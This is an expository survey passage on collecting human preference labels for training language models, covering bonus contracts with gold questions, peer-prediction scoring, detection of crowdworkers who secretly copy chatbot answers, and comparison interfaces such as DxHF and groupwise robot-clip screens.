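If the pass mark is 85, an annotator who skips a tenth of the reading loses less than 3% of the expected bonus, so slacking off a little makes sense. Raising the mark to 92 increases that loss to more than half of the expected bonus, but 6% of fully careful annotators then miss the bonus through bad luck.

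Adding gold questions eases this dilemma only slowly. If annotators' effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging someone would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But a more precise test also lets annotators work closer to the pass mark without much risk of failing. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the employer's loss from not observing effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut that loss by nearly 60%.

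Paying a small amount for each correct gold answer does better in theory, because the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Quadrupling n would then cut the loss by 75%. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that no other contract improves on that rate. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that paying this way gives the employer less control over annotators' effort. These results matter because annotators dislike risk. Someone indifferent to risk would work just as hard for one gold question with a large enough prize.

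### Finding gold questions for preferences

The contract needs gold questions, whose correct answers are certain, and these are scarce in preference data. If thoughtful people split evenly on a comparison, we can't judge an annotator's effort from their choice. Gold questions also have to resemble the ordinary ones, or annotators will recognize them and make an effort only on those.

Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to find candidate gold questions. The model estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first answer, and the algorithm keeps the comparisons for which |p − 1/2| is largest. The team tested this on six public datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by |p − 1/2|. They suggest that human experts then review the candidates, which is important because even the model's most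 extreme estimates can be wrong. If it has learned to favour long answers, for example, its gold questions will penalise annotators who don't.

They recommend using between a few dozen and about 100 gold questions, because annotators can work together to identify a small set.

In another experiment, 90 annotators on Prolific each saw nine pairs of replies and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two of the nine comparisons decided a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, these two were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence stating which reply to select for the bonus. Someone clicking at random would pass either version a quarter of the time.

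Among people given hidden gold questions, those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, and the rest on 81.1%. With the explicit instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap in accuracy was therefore 11 points with the hidden questions and 7 with the instruction. But each half of the experiment produced only 315 ordinary answers, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points and could easily be due to chance.

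There is still good reason to expect hidden questions to work better. One of the explicit checks included an instruction to select the more harmful reply. This tested whether people had noticed the instruction, which has little to do with judging safety.

All 90 annotators could earn the bonus. The experiment therefore can't show whether the bonus made anyone more accurate.

### Checking annotators without known answers

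An employer can also have an expert relabel part of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this is expensive for preferences. If 75% of careful people prefer the same answer on each comparison, a careful annotator will agree with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and an annotator who guesses on every fifth question will agree 60% of the time. The expert would have to check about 1,500 labels for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Even in their best-case calculation, where the employer knows how opinion divides on every comparison, telling annotators apart reliably took 100 to 500 labels on three of four real datasets.

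Their alternative is to measure self-agreement by giving each annotator some questions twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, someone who guesses on every fifth question will repeat theirs 86% of the time, and about 60 repeated questions are enough to detect that gap.

The method works much less well if careful people often give different answers when asked the same question again. At the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the gap shrinks to 3.6 points, and the employer would need about 700 repeated questions.

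### Whether higher pay makes labels more accurate

Experiments on pay give mixed results. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to do more work but not better work. Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses for good work improved quality on tasks where extra effort helps, such as proofreading. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate.

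None of these experiments used comparisons of chatbot answers, so we can only guess how far the results carry over. A bonus might well persuade an annotator to check an answer for dead links. But when the question is a matter of taste, such as whether gold or silver makes the better gift, a bonus may just lead annotators to guess what the employer prefers.

The form of payment probably matters too. At a fixed 30 cents per label, someone who spends 50 seconds on each comparison earns about $22 an hour. Spending half as long on each one doubles the hourly pay, unless a check catches the extra mistakes.

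*When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025, first titled *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*) argues that relying on money can make data worse. It cites a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Those who drew for a promised reward later spent less of their free time drawing than the other children did, and their drawings were slightly worse. One explanation is that people infer their motives from what they do, so the reward comes to seem like the reason for the activity. Another is that payment makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

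Santy and colleagues describe a vicious circle on annotation platforms. As interest in the work fades, employers add incentives and tighten control, and workers respond by looking for shortcuts, including language models. The researchers would prefer that employers use money sparingly and build settings people enjoy, such as games. They point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute useful material without pay.

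One objection to this argument is that the children already enjoyed drawing, whereas few people would compare chatbot answers for fun, so payment has little enjoyment to crowd out. Another is that Wikipedia's editors choose their own subjects, while a developer needs labels on particular comparisons. Santy and colleagues also equate data quality with how naturally people behave, which makes paid work inferior partly by definition.

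Some workers complain of low pay. In New Scientist interviews summarised in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an AI trainer who secretly used ChatGPT blamed starvation wages and projects that ended without warning.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction scores annotators by how well their answers predict those of others, without needing known correct answers. The simplest version, a bonus for agreeing with another annotator, is easy to game.

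Suppose one answer confidently gives a false date and the other hesitantly gives the right one. An annotator looks up the date, but expects 70% of the others to pick the confident answer without checking. The annotator therefore expects to earn the bonus 30% of the time by choosing the right answer and 70% of the time by choosing the false one. Annotators could also agree every time, without reading anything, by always choosing the first answer.

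*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that paying for agreement rewards honest rankings under certain conditions. The main condition is that annotators expect another person to be more likely to agree with them than to disagree, whatever they have noticed about the two items. This is plausible if everyone perceives the same underlying quality with some random error. It fails for the false date, and for people who know their taste is unusual.

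A penalty can remove the reward for always choosing the first answer. In a scheme that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013, the score is

agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

If everyone always chooses the first answer, they agree on all shared questions and match on all unrelated ones, so the score is 0. If honest annotators are each right 80% of the time, and the first answer is better in half of the comparisons, they agree on 68% of shared questions and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so their score is 0.18.

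*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the idea to comparisons among related items. Suppose Ana compares summaries A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Carl compares C and A. Each reports preferring the "first" or "second" summary in their pair. Ana receives a bonus if her report matches Ben's and an equal penalty if it matches Carl's. If she prefers A to B, A is probably good and B probably poor, so she should expect Ben to prefer C, his first option, and Carl to prefer A, his second. Honestly reporting "first" therefore gives her the best chance of a bonus without a penalty. The scheme assumes that people's choices broadly follow a common ranking.

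### When annotators copy a language model

These penalties don't stop annotators who all consult the same language model. Their answers agree on every shared question but on only half of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest annotators.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have the employer ask a language model the same questions and group the questions by its answers. The bonus and the penalty must both come from questions in the same group. Annotators who copy the model give the same answer to every question in a group, so their bonus and penalty cancel. Honest annotators still agree with each other more on the same question than on different ones, because they respond to things the model's answer doesn't capture.

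The table shows the scores if the language model is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors.

| Strategy that everyone follows | Ordinary score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Copy the employer's language model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choose the first answer | 0 | 0 |

Two runs of the same model can produce different labels, and workers may use a different model from the employer's. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4. When the employer and the copiers used the same model, human labels were more closely related to each other than to the copied labels, as the method requires. When they used different models, the method often removed less of the copiers' advantage.

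To test detection, the team took 10,461 preference comparisons that Miranda and colleagues had collected and replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The new score ranked a real annotator above a cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for the other methods, including Dawid-Skene. On three datasets about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, it beat the best alternative by only one or two points.

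The simulated copiers and the employer all used GPT-4 for every question. A worker who forms an opinion first and then blends it with a model's answer would be harder to detect, and the theory offers much weaker guarantees in that case. An 85% success rate at ranking pairs is too low to justify dismissing anyone on the score alone. The method may become less useful as language models get better at predicting people's preferences, because honest answers will then add less information to what the model's answers already contain.

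### How common undeclared AI use is

Most estimates of AI use by crowdworkers concern free text. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and adds a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing had noticed such use.

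That 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how many workers used AI. Researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond, while others may have missed AI use in their own data.

Rates of AI use among crowdworkers differ greatly by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 people in total and found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

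Fully automated respondents seem much rarer. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

No study appears to have measured how often annotators let a language model answer preference comparisons. The closest evidence is news reports, which show that some do but give no rate. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their work for doing this. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds that their jobs included rating ChatGPT's answers and that some projects can involve more than 10,000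 contractors. One worker said colleagues used AI "all the time".

Crowdworkers can avoid a lot of reading by having a language model compare answers for them, even though submitting a comparison takes only one click and no typing. The temptation to do this probably grows with the length of the answers.

AI help doesn't necessarily make a label worse. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* openly covered the use of language models. Undeclared use is harmful because the employer pays human rates for machine labels and mistakes them for independent human judgements. It can even make a dataset look better by raising agreement between annotators. In the example above, average agreement would rise from 68% to 71% if 30% of annotators copied the same model.

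### Countermeasures and their limits

Gold questions are a weak defence against workers who use language models. If an employer chooses comparisons where a reward model predicts the preferred response with near certainty, a language model will also answer most of them correctly. Screening workers by approval rating may not help much either, because *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that researchers routinely approve AI-assisted submissions.

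Many of the usual signs of AI use are absent when workers only click to record a preference. In a survey of 44 researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 had noticed a writing style typical of AI and 28 had noticed unusually fast work. Of these two signs, only speed applies to preference comparisons, and a worker can easily hide it by waiting before clicking.

Software that detects AI writing has trouble even with text. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that such software caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents imitating a whole person. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour worked better, although targeted prompts could hide individual traces. International Business Times Australia reports that guidelines for OpenAI's contractors tell reviewers not to use detectors and to judge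 the overall pattern of someone's work instead.

False alarms are a serious problem when AI use is rare. Prolific reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for one of its checks. If 100 out of 10,000 people used AI, the check would wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900. Even if it caught all 100 users, more than a third of the people it flagged would not have used AI.

In February 2026, Prolific also launched a check that covers every type of question, including multiple choice. In the company's own test, it detected all five AI agents. But it looks for automated environments, so it would probably miss a person who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and then clicks the same option.

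Employers can also discourage AI use by forbidding it, blocking copy and paste, or showing the text as an image. Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. One possible reason is that people who would have copied a chatbot's answer give a careless one instead. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

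In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science), two researchers likewise describe careless people as the bigger problem. Repeated questions and hidden gold questions remain useful against them. If an employer needs to be sure that a person made the judgement, a small supervised group is probably the most dependable option. This need not cost more than crowdsourcing, as the pronoun study showed with students.

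## Screens that help annotators compare long or complex outputs

Pay and checks can make annotators more careful, but a careful annotator can still miss an important difference between two long answers. The usual screen shows both answers in full, side by side. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), annotators must understand the conversation, read both answers, find the passages that deal with the same point, judge each difference and combine those judgements into one choice. They also have to remember the first answer while reading the second.

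### How people read two answers

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded this process for 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The screen blurred all the text except the words under the cursor, so the cursor's path showed what each of the 300 crowdworkers was reading. A prompt and its two answers had 356 words on average.

In 54% of cases, people went back to a part they had already left. They returned to the answer they chose more often (38%) than to the one they rejected (25%). They also skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the rejected one, so they could easily miss a serious error in the last paragraph. Annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed. Two people can also agree because they both skipped the same error. The blur slowed people down, so they may have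 skipped more than they would on an ordinary screen.

Layout also affects how people read answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 59 crowdworkers through their webcams. The crowdworkers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left-hand answer, which they also read faster.

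### Splitting answers into claims

Shi and colleagues built DxHF, a screen that divides each answer into short claims. It is based on research from the 1970s that found people often judge more accurately when they break a difficult question into parts.

The software prepares a comparison in three steps. First, a language model splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words as far as possible. Another model then reads each claim together with the conversation and gives it a relevance score from 0 to 1. Claims with lower scores appear in paler grey. Finally, the software links claims from the two answers that are similar in meaning, and a language model writes a keyword for each link.

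Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors. One answer recommends a sunny windowsill, advises watering only when the soil is dry, and adds that basil is popular in Italy. The other recommends a bright spot and daily watering. DxHF would probably link the two claims about light and the two about water, and fade the remark about Italy. The annotator could quickly see that the answers disagree about watering, but would still need to know which advice is right.

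Pointing at a claim highlights the linked claims and the matching passages in the original answers. Annotators can sort the claims by relevance, or close the lists and read only the full text.

### Accuracy and time with DxHF

Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 people recruited on Prolific. Each person made five comparisons on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF, and half of them used DxHF first. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the label in that dataset. Accuracy was 61.6% on the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.03). Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

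The gain rose to 6.4 points when the team left out people who gave the highest certainty rating. This fits the idea that splitting a question helps people who are unsure. But participants rated their certainty after using each screen, so the screen may have affected who counted as uncertain.

The 4.7-point gain in accuracy, from 61.6% to 66.3%, doubles the information in each label, from 0.039 to 0.078 bits by the formula 1 − H(q). Both amounts are small because the labels are close to guesswork. Near 50% accuracy, information grows roughly with the square of the distance from 50%, and that distance rose from 11.6 to 16.3 points.

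If DxHF doubles the information per label, it yields more information per hour than the ordinary screen whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds. For example, if an ordinary comparison takes a minute, an hour of work yields about 2.4 bits on the ordinary screen and 3.6 bits with DxHF. The extra time DxHF takes might also shrink with practice, since participants used it for only five comparisons.

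However, a p-value of 0.03 is compatible with a true gain of about half a point to nine points. If the true gain were one point, each label would carry only 18% more information, and DxHF would be worth the extra time only if ordinary comparisons took longer than about 100 seconds.

The study also used only ten different comparisons. The statistical test indicates that other people would probably show a gain on these ten, but it doesn't indicate whether the gain would extend to other material. The team excluded answers with fewer than five sentences, pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. We therefore don't know whether DxHF would help an expert compare two technical reports, where a better screen might be most valuable.

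### A weak reference answer

The reference labels are another limitation because they also came from crowdworkers. Shi and colleagues describe them as the most popular votes, but de Langis and colleagues report that only one annotator judged each item in the original dataset. Crowdworkers in their study agreed with those labels just 59% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found signs that HH-RLHF has noisier labels than some other preference datasets, and that its paired answers are more alike.

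Random errors in the reference labels would make DxHF's benefit look smaller than it is. If the reference labels are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the participants' errors, the measured accuracies correspond to true accuracies of about 69% and 77%, and the information per label would still roughly double. Errors that the participants share with the original annotators are more troubling. If the original annotators favoured answers with many relevant-looking facts, a screen that lists such facts could increase participants' agreement with them without improving participants' judgement.

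Before the human study, the team also tested the idea on 50 comparisons with simulated annotators. A language model scored either whole answers or their separate claims, and the simulated annotator then chose an answer using the Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter, β, setting its reliability. Splitting the answers into claims improved accuracy when β was low. This is weak evidence, because the paper's formula adds up the claims' scores, although the text describes an average. Adding up scores can make the choices less random even if splitting the text does nothing to help a reader. For example, if β is 1 and answer A scores 0.1 higher than answer B, a simulated annotator comparing whole answers picks A 52.5% of the time. If A instead has ten claims that each score 0.1 higher, the sums differ by 1 and the annotator picks A 73% of the time.

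Shi and colleagues say DxHF isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Its list of claims may be nearly the same for a kind reply and a curt one, or for a clear explanation and one that gives the same facts in a confusing order. One participant warned that analysing the parts can mislead annotators who don't also read the whole text.

### Comparing groups of robot movements

Some outputs, such as video clips of a simulated robot, are easier to take in at a glance. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a screen on which people compare whole groups of these clips.

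One half of the screen shows a circular chart of all the clips. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and the outer rings combine similar clips into increasingly large groups. The similarity measure allows for differences in timing, so a slow hop and a fast hop can be in the same group. Clicking on a segment selects its clips. The other half of the screen plays two selected groups side by side. Users can remove clips that don't fit or move them to the other group before saying which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

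Coloured lines across the chart connect clips that the user has already compared. Grey lines mark suggested new comparisons on which three reward models disagree. Users can follow these suggestions or explore the chart themselves.

The software turns one choice between groups into several labels. If a group of four clips loses to a group of six, it creates six labels, each pairing a clip from one group with a clip from the other. When the team tried using all 24 possible pairs instead, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

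OpenAI used a similar approach for text. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. OpenAI processed all the comparisons from one prompt together in training, because they were closely related and treating them separately made overfitting more likely.

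### More labels from ten experts

Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work tried both the groupwise screen and an ordinary one that showed two clips at a time. They spent 21 minutes on each, giving feedback to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. They produced 86.7% more labels with the groupwise screen, and 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% on the ordinary screen. The team could count errors because the simulation had a known true reward.

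The 86.7% figure overstates the gain in information because it counts the labels the software created from each choice between groups, and one mistaken choice can produce several wrong labels.

Robots trained with the groupwise screen earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groupwise screen led to the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. If the two screens were equally good, it would still do so in seven or more sessions 17% of the time.

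Participants rated the groupwise screen as more efficient and useful but harder to use, and in several comments they described it as more demanding. They first trained on the two screens for 30 minutes, longer than they then spent giving feedback on either one. The training time would matter little for annotators who work on a project for weeks, but it could cancel the benefit for crowdworkers who stay for half an hour.

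### The gain in simulation

The paper's other headline figure, a 69.34% higher return for the trained policy, comes from simulated annotators. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and its return is the total reward it earns. Kompatscher and colleagues simulated three ways of collecting labels on six tasks, with five runs each:

| Simulated annotator | Average number of labels | Reported gain over pairs | Average score with equal numbers of labels |
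|---|---|---|---|
| Compares pairs chosen by the algorithm | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Compares groups chosen by the algorithm | 1,209 | 41.3% | 0.00 |
| Finds groups by exploring | 690 | 69.34% | 0.92 |

The percentages appear to be differences on a rescaled measure of reward, not ratios. The paper gives the gap between the two groupwise methods as 28.04%, which is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3. Actual reward rose from 1,221 to 2,053 for the hopping robot, but only from 762 to 770 in a simple grid world.

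In the last column, all three methods had the same number of labels. Exploring still had the highest average, but its lead over ordinary pairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Comparing groups chosen by the algorithm did significantly worse than comparing pairs. A label from a group therefore seems to be less useful than a label from a pair, unless the annotator chooses the groups well.

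The simulation also made exploration easier, because the exploring annotator knew the true average reward of every group and used it to choose comparisons that ranged from the worst behaviour to the best. A person has to judge how good each group is by watching the clips. The experts found only about a third of their comparisons by exploring.

The approach may be hard to extend to language models, because an annotator can watch several short clips at once but cannot read twelve essays that way. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and expect their chart to scale poorly to the much wider range of outputs that a language model produces.

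### RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF

Screens are difficult to compare if every team builds its own software. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) offers a configurable platform for comparing them. People can rate or rank a robot's behaviour, correct an action, demonstrate a better one or mark the important parts of an image. Researchers can switch each option on or off and record how people use it. Metz and colleagues had not yet tested the platform in a large user study when they published it.

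*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) combined a similar platform with data from about 100 crowdworkers on 30 tasks. On three driving tasks, cars trained on the crowdworkers' comparisons succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 70% for cars trained on a reward that experts designed by hand and 63% for cars trained on labels from a simulated annotator.

In a separate check on one driving task, crowdworkers' labels reached 98% agreement with expert labels. The team had given the crowdworkers worked examples and discarded labels from those who did badly on questions with known answers. The 98% therefore covers only the labels the team kept, and it doesn't measure how much the screen helped.

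Uni-RLHF also lets annotators mark which objects in an image matter. Software outlines every object it detects, and the annotator deselects the irrelevant ones. Annotators don't have to draw the outlines themselves, but an inattentive annotator will leave irrelevant objects selected and may not notice an object the software missed.

### Whether the display steers the answer

DxHF makes some claims look more important than others. Even though it doesn't suggest which answer to choose, this emphasis could influence the choice, particularly if people have no firm preference beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of research showing that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in their surroundings.

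*Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which highlighted passages attracted readers' eyes whether or not they were important. In the paper's own study of 12 people, highlighting did not significantly improve memory for facts, and it made readers feel more rushed.

Emphasis can help when the software directs attention to the right place. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people corrected boxes that software had drawn around objects in images. Those who were shown which box edges were uncertain worked more accurately and faster. But the researchers could check these corrections because an object's edge has a correct position, whereas which claim matters most in an answer may depend on the reader.

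Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that people can correct a bad choice by software only if they notice it and have enough context to judge it. One of the three searched the web for how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. The automatic answers gave surprisingly high rates for women over 35, with no sign that they had left out two facts: the figures covered only assisted reproduction, and the rate for younger women was even higher.

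*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) recommends fading less important words while keeping the whole text legible. DxHF applies this fading to extracted claims instead. If the language model drops a condition while splitting a sentence into claims, the annotator can notice only by checking the original. Linking claims between the two answers can expose some omissions, since a warning that appears in only one answer will have no match in the other, but it can't reveal a warning that both answers lack.

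Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF could introduce its own bias. To limit this, they kept the claims close to the original wording and order, and left the full answers available. Kompatscher and colleagues instead hid the model's predicted rewards so that users would rely on their own preferences.

Higher accuracy would not rule out steering. Suppose annotators normally match the reference 61.6% of the time. With DxHF, they pick the answer with more dark-coloured claims in 30% of cases and judge as before in the rest. If the answer with more dark-coloured claims matches the reference for three quarters of the pairs, overall accuracy would rise to 65.6%, close to the measured result, even though nobody had read more carefully. On the quarter of pairs where that answer doesn't match the reference, accuracy would fall to 43%, so adding annotators would make a majority vote more likely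 to be wrong.

The gaze study by Chang and colleagues shows that an ordinary screen can also influence people. Developers can largely cancel the effect of position by randomly assigning answers to the left and right. But random assignment can't cancel the effect of relevance scores, because they depend on the content and every annotator sees the same claim faded.

The experiment closest to a test of steering is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one feature at a time. Shi and colleagues had 36 people make three comparisons with each of three versions of DxHF, giving 108 answers per version. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without links and about 63% without fading. The full version therefore had only about one more correct answer than the version without links and four more than the version without fading, and the team reports no significance test for these differences.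 Participants rated the full version as the most useful.

The ablation shows that people liked the features, but gives little evidence that either one improved accuracy. It also can't show whether fading pushed people towards a particular answer. To test that, researchers could show the same pair to different annotators, randomly vary which claims are faded, and see whether the choices change. Reliably detecting a shift of five percentage points would take about 1,600 labels per version.

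People can also decide what is relevant before software searches the answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype in which experts list the information a good answer should contain, and a language model checks which outputs contain it. The model can still overlook a passage or match it wrongly. Writing the list takes time, so this method makes most sense when many outputs answer the same question.

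## Question wording, answer formats, annotator training and AI suggestions

The question annotators are asked affects what they judge, just as an interface such as DxHF affects what they notice. Training algorithms use a formula that assumes people answer that question in a particular way. If annotators judge differently, an algorithm can learn the wrong reward even from careful, consistent labels. Researchers usually respond by looking for a formula that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to judge in the way the formula assumes.

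### Two ways to judge a path

Participants compared short paths that a van took through a grid of streets. Each move lost 1 point, or 2 on brick, and a square with a coin added 1 point. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Participants learned these rules beforehand, and the team used the same rules to determine the true reward of every path.

A preference model is the formula that links rewards to choices. Under the partial return model, people compare the points each van has collected so far. Under the regret model, they compare how much each van has given up relative to the best possible driving:

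regret = best final score from the start − best final score after the path

Suppose the destination is five moves ahead and the two squares behind the van hold coins. The best final score is 46, from four moves at −1 and a fifth worth 50. The first van drives three moves towards the destination. It has −3 points but can still finish with 46, so its regret is 0. A second van backs over both coins and then moves one square forward. It has 0 points, but it is now six moves away and can finish with at most 45, so its regret is 1. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the second van 95% of the time, and the regret model predicts 27%.

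This difference matters when annotators compare parts of a longer piece of work, such as an AI agent's first ten minutes on a programming task, but it disappears when they compare single, complete replies, as they do in most language model training.

### Displaying numbers, training people and rewording the question

In one experiment, people saw each path's partial return (its score so far) or its regret, but were not told to use the number. This was a proof of concept, since the reward is not known in advance in a real project. In another, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 comparisons, 12 of them with feedback. A third experiment changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which suggests partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?",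 which suggests regret.

The table shows the share of labels that matched the target model, first in the control group and then in the group the team tried to influence.

| Change | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
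| New wording only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people both had clear effects. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. The trained groups also saw a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" That question asks for a calculation rather than a preference, so it may account for part of the training effect.

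Training in partial return carried over to a new game about a spaceship, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused, and the team suspects this is why. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's labels already matched regret 73% of the time.

The effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points collected and where the van ended up, including good or bad luck in the tunnels. Instead, the question shifted answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck and counts only the quality of the decisions.

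Except in the first experiment, these results come from nine or ten people per group, and the main significance tests treat each person's 50 or so labels as separate observations. In the wording experiment, the team also discarded data from 33 of the 60 people because they failed comprehension or attention checks.

The team then trained reward models on the labels and counted how often a van that maximised the learned reward drove almost perfectly. The influenced groups' labels usually led to better driving than the control group's. This included the regret wording, which had not measurably changed the labels, so chance may have played a part. The exception was training people in partial return. When both paths last three moves, adding the same constant to the reward for every move leaves the comparison unchanged. The labels then can't show whether moving loses points or earns them, and a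 van trained with the wrong constant may never finish its route. Comparisons between paths of different lengths can settle this, but only 72 of the 500 were of that kind.

### A better label or a different judgement

These methods may replace people's own way of judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the methods leave a person's underlying reward alone and change only how the person turns it into a choice. That is plausible in the van game, where the points were fixed and everyone knew them.

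After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Participants in the partial return group gave labels that fit the formula, but often seem to have done so against their own judgement.

The team's answer is weaker outside the game, where people have no table of points to consult. An annotator comparing two tutoring sessions may choose the one in which the pupil finished the exercise if asked about immediate outcomes, but the one in which the pupil made mistakes and understood them if asked about good teaching. Both labels can be accurate, but a developer who reads one as an answer to the other question will train the wrong behaviour. Training annotators to judge in a set way therefore makes most sense when the developer wants that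 judgement for its own sake, and is harder to justify when the only reason is that the formula is convenient.

A developer can also ask both questions. In the paper's lottery example, the partial return question shows that winning is better than losing, and the regret question shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

Even without training, annotators sometimes change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they approved of.

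### What different answer formats record

Other formats record more than a binary choice does, but at a cost.

| Format | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strength scale, such as "slightly better" or "much better" | Separates firm preferences from weak ones | People use the steps differently |
| Tie option | Separates indifference from preference | Offers an easy way out of hard comparisons |
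| Ranking of several outputs | Gives several comparisons for one reading of each output | One misjudged output can spoil several labels |
| Rating of one output | Needs no second output | The same person's scores can vary widely |
| Written comment | Gives a reason | Needs conversion before most algorithms can use it |
| Edit | Shows what a better output looks like | Takes much longer |

The strength scale carries real information: in the small repeat study described earlier, people's firmer preferences were more stable.

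Reward-model training can treat a tie as half a vote for each output, which pulls their rewards closer together. Forcing indifferent people to choose has the same effect on average if they choose at random, but it adds noise. If they choose by habit, it also adds bias. Discarding ties, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with "can't tell" answers, loses the information that two outputs are about equally good. Their control group gave 27 such answers out of 500, while people trained to compare scores gave 3.

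A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, but some can be inferred from the others. Four outputs can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, compared with up to 6 bits for six independent binary choices.

### Designers' choices, comments, sketches and edits

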